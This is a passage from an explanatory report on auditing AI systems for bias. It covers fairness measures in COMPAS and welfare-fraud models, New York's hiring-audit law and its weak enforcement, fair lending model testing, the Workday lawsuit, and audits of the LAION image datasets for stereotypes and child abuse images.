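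Chouldechova's paper gives a way to estimate that difference. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flags. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. One way to remove this gap is to set a different cut-off score for each race, but that is disparate treatment.

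The right measure also depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to connect people with help, so a flag may benefit them. The people the tool wrongly passes over then have the strongest complaint, and the false negative rate matters more.

Amsterdam had to make this choice when it built a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on four measures. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. These wrongly flagged applicants made up 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. On these three measures, the model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants.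 But its flags were wrong 39.6% of the time for Dutch applicants and 33.3% of the time for non-Dutch applicants, so Dutch applicants were worse off on the fourth measure.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training data and largely succeeded on that measure, but the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. The model also failed to reduce the number of investigations, and the city shelved it. Its choice of measure was open and reasonable, but another city with the same data could reasonably have chosen a different one.

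No fairness measure is neutral, so a law that requires AI systems to be "fair" without naming a measure leaves the choice to whoever applies the law, which may be a court, an auditor or the developer. Requiring only accuracy and ignoring group differences is also a choice, since it accepts whatever gaps in error rates result.

A rule that requires disclosure but sets no pass mark avoids much of this problem. For each race, ProPublica published the number of reoffenders who were flagged and missed, and the number of non-reoffenders who were flagged and cleared. Anyone can use those counts to calculate error rates and check for predictive parity and demographic parity. The rule would still have to specify which groups to compare, which cut-off to use and which outcome to count.

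### Systems that fail every measure

The impossibility results justify only the gaps that differing base rates make unavoidable, and some systems do much worse. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* examined a model that Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used to find suspicious claims for a benefit paid to parents of sick children. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The agency had picked 1,047 of them at random, which made it possible to estimate how often people in each group made mistakes.

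Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to flag them. Among people who had made no mistake, it was more than 1.7 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. Its flags were slightly less reliable for women, and it missed more of the men who had made mistakes. Women therefore did worse on demographic parity, both error rates, and predictive parity, and base rates can't explain any of these gaps.

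The results for people with a foreign background were more like those for COMPAS. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background. But the model's flags were right more often for people with a foreign background.

The model passed for women when Lighthouse Reports applied the agency's own fairness check to these data. The first step of the check, which the agency had designed, was so lenient that a model could pass while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. The agency also argued that wrongful selection was no disadvantage, because a human investigator made the final decision. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that the agency suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened.

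A regulator could act against systems like this one without settling the COMPAS dispute. Some faults can be found without statistics. For example, the ICO audited recruitment tools that let employers filter out candidates by protected characteristic. The Swedish case was unusually clear because the agency had a random sample. But an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so an auditor of a hiring tool often can't tell whether base rates explain a gap between groups.

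### Why a pass threshold doesn't carry over

After choosing a measure, a regulator still has to decide how large a gap to allow. Ferrara argues that a fixed limit works badly across groups of different sizes. In a small group, such as Black women over 60 in one company's applicant pool, chance alone can push the gap over the limit, while a real disparity in a large group can stay under it.

Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, found that a threshold set for one place can also fail when a regulator applies it in another. They used simulated cities because nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair. Their measure compares pairs of similarly qualified people who live in different areas and records how often the person in the area with more residents from the protected group gets the worse outcome. This sometimes happens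 by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where.

The study set a threshold that about 5% of fair cities would exceed, based on cities where outcomes did not cluster by area. It then applied this threshold to fair cities where outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets. The test wrongly flagged 21.0% of these cities as unfair when the auditor knew each area's true make-up and each person's true merit, and 9.2% when the auditor had to estimate them. Calibrating the test separately for each city lowered these rates to 6.2% and 3.4%.

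Two of the simulated cities show, between them, both kinds of mistake. Under the borrowed threshold of 0.0441, a fair city failed with a score of 0.0468 and an unfair city passed with 0.0405. When Jafta and colleagues judged each city by its own threshold, 0.0508 for the fair one and 0.0396 for the unfair one, both verdicts were correct.

Jafta and colleagues recommend that regulators standardise the audit procedure and let the threshold vary. Before anyone sees the outcomes, the regulator would declare which people count as comparable and how much geographical variation is legitimate. These are value judgements too, and different choices can change the audit's result. The evidence comes from simulations of decisions tied to places, such as lending, insurance and policing, so a fixed threshold might work better where geography matters less. Under realistic conditions, the recalibrated audit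 detected only 22.4% of the unfair cities, so passing it would be poor evidence that a system is fair.

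## New York's hiring audits and bias testing in lending

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, names one fairness measure for hiring software and requires employers to publish their results. It sets no passing score, so it avoids much of the argument over COMPAS. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for much longer, under a system that relies on government examiners. Both regimes sit outside AI safety law, so they help show whether older kinds of law are enough to uncover discrimination.

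### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law might therefore cover a scoring program at one employer but not at another.

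An employer with a covered tool has to do the following:

1. Hire an independent auditor to test the tool every year. The auditor reports results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that selects candidates, the result is the share of each group that it selects. For a tool that scores them, it is the share of each group that scores above the median.
2. Publish a summary of the latest audit on its website.
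3. Tell candidates about the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. *Null Compliance* adds that candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer needn't offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The notice must come ten business days in advance, as *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, points out.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, but the law puts the duties on employers because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Applicants can't sue under the law.

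### Calculating an impact ratio

The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each combination of two races and two sexes.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 105 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 0.90 |
| White applicants | 200 | 105 | 52.5% | 1.00 |
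| Black applicants | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 0.90 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White women | 100 | 55 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 55 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.73 |

This tool's results look fine for sex and race separately, but the impact ratio for Black women is below the federal four-fifths guideline of 0.8. An auditor who skipped the combined categories would miss this disparity.

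Chance could also produce a low ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test for this:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Comparing Black women with white women in the table gives a z of 2.12. With the same selection rates but only 20 applicants in each group, z would be 0.95, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

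Local Law 144 requires employers to report impact ratios but doesn't require any particular result. An auditor can calculate the ratios without knowing how well the rejected applicants would have performed, but they can't show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

### Few employers publish audits

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other sectors may differ. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

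The other 373 employers published no audit, but they may still have followed the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider can't check. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Researchers therefore can't calculate the share of employers that don't comply, although they can count those that do.

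Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors among the 16 experts and practitioners interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths guideline. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day.

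Connecticut has tried to change this incentive. Its new AI law, SB 5, requires employers to notify applicants about such tools from October 2027 but doesn't require audits. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the law also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. An employer that tests carefully could therefore benefit in court, though applicants may never see the results.

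### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit counts toward that 53% if it has a single low ratio, and the reports in *Null Compliance* contained about 30 ratios each, so the result conflicts less with that study's nine low ratios than it seems to. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

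Missing data make the published ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the ratios by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. Suppose another 100 people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool selected none of them, the women's selection rate would be 95/300, or 32%. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 195/300, or 65%. The men's rate would stay at 52.5%, so the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.24.

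On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed their missing data could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that people with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Sixteen percent of the audit reports relied on "test data" instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too little history for a statistically meaningful audit. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and random scores tend to look fair whatever the tool does.

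The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They don't cover age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems to employers or auditors breaking the rules, so an honest audit that follows the rules can still miss discrimination.

### How pooling jobs can hide a disparity

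The city's rules let an auditor combine data from different jobs, and from different employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had figures so similar that they probably came from the same analyses of the vendor HireVue's tools. Readers often can't tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit.

Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study by Bommasani and colleagues, explained the danger to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a tool that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The numbers might look like this:

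| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71, for white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, for Black applicants |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths guideline for both jobs but passes perfectly when the auditor adds them together.

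Pooling jobs can even hide a disparity that runs the same way in every job. Suppose the tool selects 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants for finance jobs. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 in both. If 150 Black applicants apply to the warehouse and 50 to finance, the tool selects 90 + 15 = 105 of the 200. If 50 white applicants apply to the warehouse and 150 to finance, it selects 40 + 60 = 100 of the 200. The pooled selection rate is slightly higher for Black applicants because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

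Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in real data from pymetrics, a hiring vendor that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as planning and appetite for risk. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random players. It then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the research agreement, pymetrics could not veto or edit the findings.

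Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But at 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Asian applicants had the same kind of gap at 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications. If pymetrics had recommended every group at the affected positions at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

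The data predate Local Law 144, so the study doesn't show that a particular New York audit missed these disparities. But researchers from pymetrics had earlier analysed pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under federal guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish pooled results from results for each position, and recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

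That would be an improvement, but an auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some low ratios by chance. Before correcting for this, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions. They also had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. A small employer might never have enough applicants for a reliable result on any one job, so pooled figures would still have some use alongside the separate ones.

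An audit of a single employer also can't show how applicants fare across employers that use the same vendor's software. Among applicants to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Detecting this pattern involves following applicants across employers, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

### Weak enforcement

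In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because applicants usually can't tell whether an employer used a covered tool.

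The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had published the results. All 32 companies had published audits, so even a flawless check would have missed employers that had published nothing.

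Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

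WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is an early focus for the department. Stronger enforcement should produce more audits, but it can't fix the pooling and the missing data unless the city also changes its rules, which allow both.

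### How lenders test their models

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid discrimination in lending. Regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can send examiners into a lender to look for it, even if no one has complained. The EEOC, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints to enforce employment law.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how this works in practice. Everyone they spoke to at an institution covered by the lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team. Details varied, but the testing usually went like this:

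1. The team rates each model by how directly it affects consumers. A model that approves or prices loans gets the closest attention.
2. Reviewers go through the model's inputs, looking for protected characteristics and for close stand-ins. Some keep a green list of variables with a clear link to creditworthiness, a yellow list that needs more analysis and a red list that modellers may not use.
3. For the riskiest models, the team compares outcomes between groups, often with the same impact ratio that New York uses. Lenders are wary of collecting customers' race, but a CFPB paper described a way to estimate it from surnames and addresses.
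4. If the gap is too large, the team searches for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity.

The most common search method is to remove one input, retrain the model and compare the results. Suppose a lender's model gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.74. If removing one input, such as time at the current address, raises the ratio to 0.82 and the model predicts defaults almost as accurately, the lender has a good reason to switch. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the target. Local Law 144 doesn't require such a search, so a New York employer that finds a ratio of 0.74 can publish it and keep using the tool.

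Participants said that fear of examiners, more than fear of lawsuits, drove this work. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Another warned that a company can increase its legal risk by testing for bias when the law doesn't require it. New York employers face the same problem when they publish audit results. The interviews can't show how much discrimination the testing prevents, but they suggest that regular inspections make companies look for it.

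The testing also has weaknesses. Regulators have never set a clear threshold, so companies choose their own. One lender treated a disparity as low risk if the predicted default rates for each group matched past default rates, a standard similar to the one Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Teams mostly test for race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics. The lending laws don't cover companies that sell credit scores to lenders.

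Lenders' caution about disparate treatment also makes bias harder to correct. Many don't let modellers see customers' race or bias test results, in case race influences the model's design. An engineer explained that modellers might hear only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. One institution let its modellers run an automatic bias estimate but limited how often, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the hidden demographic information.

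### Fair lending and "safety and soundness"

US bank supervisors treat fair lending separately from "safety and soundness", meaning whether a bank is financially healthy and manages its risks well. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the CFPB much of the responsibility for fair lending at the largest banks and left their safety and soundness to the banking regulators. Lenders divide the work similarly, with model risk staff mainly checking that a model performs well and fair lending staff checking it for discrimination. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the two teams have to "hash it out" when a fairer model performs slightly worse.

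Many people who want to keep fairness out of AI safety law recommend a similar division, in which different experts apply different rules to the same system. Banking has kept such a division for decades and still produces regular bias testing. The analogy is loose because an unsound bank poses a very different danger from a model that helps someone build a weapon.

The division also doesn't guarantee that fairness gets equal weight. Fair lending teams usually only advise, and executives can decide that a less discriminatory model isn't worth the cost. One participant complained that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, yet reject a fairer model over a smaller drop. If a model is still sound enough to use after falling that far, the fairer one should be too.

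Testing that depends on examiners is also vulnerable if the government cuts back enforcement. Since the interviews, the CFPB has removed disparate-impact liability from its main rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as part of a wider federal retreat from enforcing it. Lenders may keep their teams, because courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering disparate impact, but the teams have lost much of their leverage over executives.

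### *Mobley v. Workday*

Hiring has no equivalent of bank examiners, so applicants who suspect discrimination often have to go to court. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that companies using its tools had turned him down for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, Dunham reports, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The lawsuit could therefore make a vendor directly liable, which Local Law 144 does not.

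In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to bring their age discrimination claims against Workday as a collective, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Local Law 144's audits don't cover age, so even perfect compliance would have given them no evidence. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

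The dispute is now about whether the applicants can represent nationwide classes with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday says the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It also says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them.

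Workday's argument partly resembles the criticism of pooled audits. If a tool affects applicants differently from one job to the next, a single finding about all of them could be wrong for many. But an applicant who sues alone can point only to their own rejections, and calculating an impact ratio requires many applicants. A hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday wins, the collective's members will have to pursue their claims individually. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

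## The LAION image datasets and what dataset audits find

New York's hiring audits measure what a finished tool does, but auditors can also examine the data a model learned from. The best-studied examples are the image datasets of LAION, a non-profit that makes free datasets for AI research. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 414 million captioned pictures. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.8 billion, and developers used parts of it to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Because LAION published both datasets, outsiders could examine them without a company's permission. They found racist and sexist stereotypes, and later images of child sexual abuse.

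### How LAION made and documented the datasets

LAION started from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. It took each image's address and alt-text, the description web pages provide for people who can't see the picture. Many of these descriptions are poor, and billions of pictures are too many to check by hand. LAION therefore used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, and discarded pairs that scored below a cut-off. LAION distributes only the links and captions, so anyone who trains a model on them has to download the pictures.

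Dataset makers can describe such choices in a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about where the data came from, what it contains and how people should use it. LAION-5B's makers warned that it contained sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, and said they had kept it for safety researchers to study. Users who read such a warning know to be careful, but not how much of the material there is or which groups it concerns.

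### Searching by group

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) began by typing ordinary words into a search tool for LAION-400M. Searches for "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" returned pictures from pornographic websites.

The search tool used CLIP, so the fault could have been in the tool and not the dataset. To check, the researchers searched the captions directly for "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "Latina" and "nun", and counted how often the caption or web address also contained a term such as "porn", "hot" or "rape". Such terms appeared with 34.1% of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi", 28.2% of those containing "Latina" and 16.4% of those containing "nun". LAION had put the share of explicit material in the whole dataset at under 1%.

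These percentages may well be too high. A simple text match doesn't distinguish innocent uses from sexual ones, and if it counts parts of words, it will flag "photo" because it contains "hot". LAION's filter rated 79% of the flagged "Desi" pictures as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the filter was unreliable, but their word list could also explain the result. They also gave no figures for a comparison word such as "French". Searching by group is an easy way to find where a problem might be, but it doesn't measure the problem well.

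### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared captions in LAION-400M with those in the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. The researchers sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, 16 million in all. They used a program called pysentimiento to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or aimed at particular people, and flagged a caption if any of these probabilities was above 50%.

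The flagged share was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger dataset, a relative increase of at least 12% even after allowing for sampling error. At those rates, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million flagged captions and the larger dataset about 8 million.

In this case the bad data grew faster than the dataset, although some developers had argued that size would make up for bad data. But the study compared only two datasets, and LAION had also lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger one, so looser filtering may explain the increase better than size does.

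The classifier's hate scores are also open to dispute. It gave a 90% probability of hatefulness to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants and that tax rises would destroy American jobs. Some people would call that caption hateful, while others would call it ordinary politics. Like toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers can also work badly for speakers of African American English, so an audit that relies on one could count Black people's own speech as hateful.

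*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each dataset, on 597 standardised portraits. For each portrait, the model picked the best match from eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on the smaller dataset labelled 14.0% of the Black men as criminals, while the one trained on the larger dataset labelled 77.4%. For Black women, the figure rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

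This result is real but doesn't apply to models in general. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 models and found that the effect of a larger dataset depended on the size of the model. The choice of labels matters too, since seven of the eight were insulting. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a newer collection of web images, describes a similar test whose labels included race and gender groups. Its models classified at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human. Those models were different and were trained on different data, but part of the gap could come from including a larger number of harmless labels.

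### Labelling the people in the pictures

Most of this work examined captions, which are much cheaper to process than pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the pictures themselves, using a copy with about 91% of the original dataset:

1. A detection program found the people in each picture. The researchers kept the 200 million who were large enough to judge.
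2. Three AI models labelled a sample by apparent gender and race, and the researchers kept examples on which the models agreed.
3. The researchers trained a classifier on those examples and ran it on all 200 million people.
4. Two human annotators labelled 648 images as a check.

The human check showed how subjective racial labels are. The classifier's agreement with the annotators was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.65. The classifier also marked race as unclear for more than half the people.

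Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%. White people were the largest racial group, about four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest. The researchers then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of these pictures was 57% higher than their share of the whole dataset. Black people's share was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

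A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim or a police officer, but a model can still learn the association. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender with 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they compared the share of women in matching LAION pictures with how strongly a model linked the word to women. The imbalance in the data predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

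This correlation is good evidence that biased data leads to biased models. But the researchers did not retrain a model on corrected data, so it doesn't show that rebalancing would remove 60–70% of the bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions matched pictures of people who weren't white.

### Finding child sexual abuse images

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images. US law forbids most researchers from viewing such images, even to confirm what they are, so David Thiel needed a way to find them without looking. Thiel explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

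1. Thiel took the pictures that LAION's own filter rated most likely to be explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service compares a picture's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images, checked the matches.
3. Thiel searched the dataset for pictures similar to the confirmed ones and ran hundreds of thousands of new candidates through PhotoDNA.
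4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for abuse images that weren't on any list. The Canadian centre checked the likeliest ones.
5. Thiel compared exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This works only if the two files are identical.

The audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked.

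Dataset audits therefore found both discrimination and an undisputed danger. The audits of LAION-5B for hate and for child abuse both used the published links and captions, LAION's filter scores and automated classifiers. A regulator with the power to inspect training data for one of these problems could check for the other with little extra work. The case for sharing access is stronger here than in the health-care study, where the decisive evidence was in a hospital's records.

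Audits for child abuse images and audits for stereotypes need some different expertise, even when they share access to a dataset. Child protection organisations hold the fingerprint lists and the legal authority to check matches, but they have no special skill in judging stereotypes. Child abuse images also fall outside safety in the narrow sense, so the LAION audits provide little evidence on whether a team that tests AI models for help with weapons should also test for bias.

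### What LAION did

LAION withdrew both datasets the day before the Stanford report came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. It also removed about 65 million other pairs that looked suspicious, and a stricter edition left out 176 million, including most of the pornography. These large deletions also hide which of the removed links led to abuse images. If LAION had removed only those links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions.

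The figure of 2,236, which LAION calls an upper limit in disputing claims of many thousands, is a limit only for images that child protection organisations already knew about. Thiel had guessed that the true number was two to five times what the audit found. LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn an organisation privately so that it can fix a problem before others exploit it.

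The revision targeted abuse images, pornography and children's private information, not racist captions or stereotypes. The 2021 audit had led to no withdrawal. The law helps explain the difference, because possessing child abuse images is a serious crime, while possessing stereotyped captions is generally legal. A fairness finding about training data may therefore change little unless a law requires the dataset's maker to act on it.

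Withdrawing a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel estimated that people had probably derived thousands of models from it by then.

### Whether filtering data changes the model

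Deleting known abuse images from training data protects the victims in them, but even removing every such image may not stop a model from generating new ones. The Stanford report noted that an image generator can combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. Thiel suggested more drastic options, such as leaving out all explicit material or all pictures of children.

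Filters also miss a lot. *DataComp* reports that models trained on pictures with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender well above chance, possibly because clothes and surroundings give clues. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found another possible reason when they audited CommonPool, the 12.8 billion captioned pictures behind DataComp. From a 0.1% sample, they estimated that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces. They also estimated that the dataset included at least 136,000 pictures of résumés.

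Filtering can also remove material by or about minorities. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the best-matching 30%. The filter rejected captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. But the filter did not disadvantage every minority, since pictures that the researchers' method grouped as Black passed most often. Those it grouped as Asian passed least often.

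Data can also pass every screening test and still harm the model that learns from it.

A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) compared face recognition models trained on different racial mixes. Training on equal numbers from four groups gave an average accuracy of 70.4%, with a gap of 8.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-recognised groups. Training only on African faces gave an average accuracy of 71.1% and a gap of 3.5 points. Rules about training data, such as the EU's data-quality duties and China's sampling requirements, therefore can't replace tests of the finished model. However, this was one experiment on one task, which isn't enough to conclude that developers should train on a single group.

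### Secret training data

Many leading developers don't let outsiders see their training data. Birhane and colleagues note that independent auditors can't examine OpenAI's original CLIP dataset or several of Google's datasets. Thiel told Hendrix that the Stanford audit was possible only because LAION had been open about its data. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. LAION drew public criticism partly because it had published its data, which gives other developers a reason to keep theirs secret.

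Some companies audit their own data. 404 Media reports that the developers of Google's first Imagen model checked LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google never released that model. But outsiders know about the check only because the developers disclosed it.

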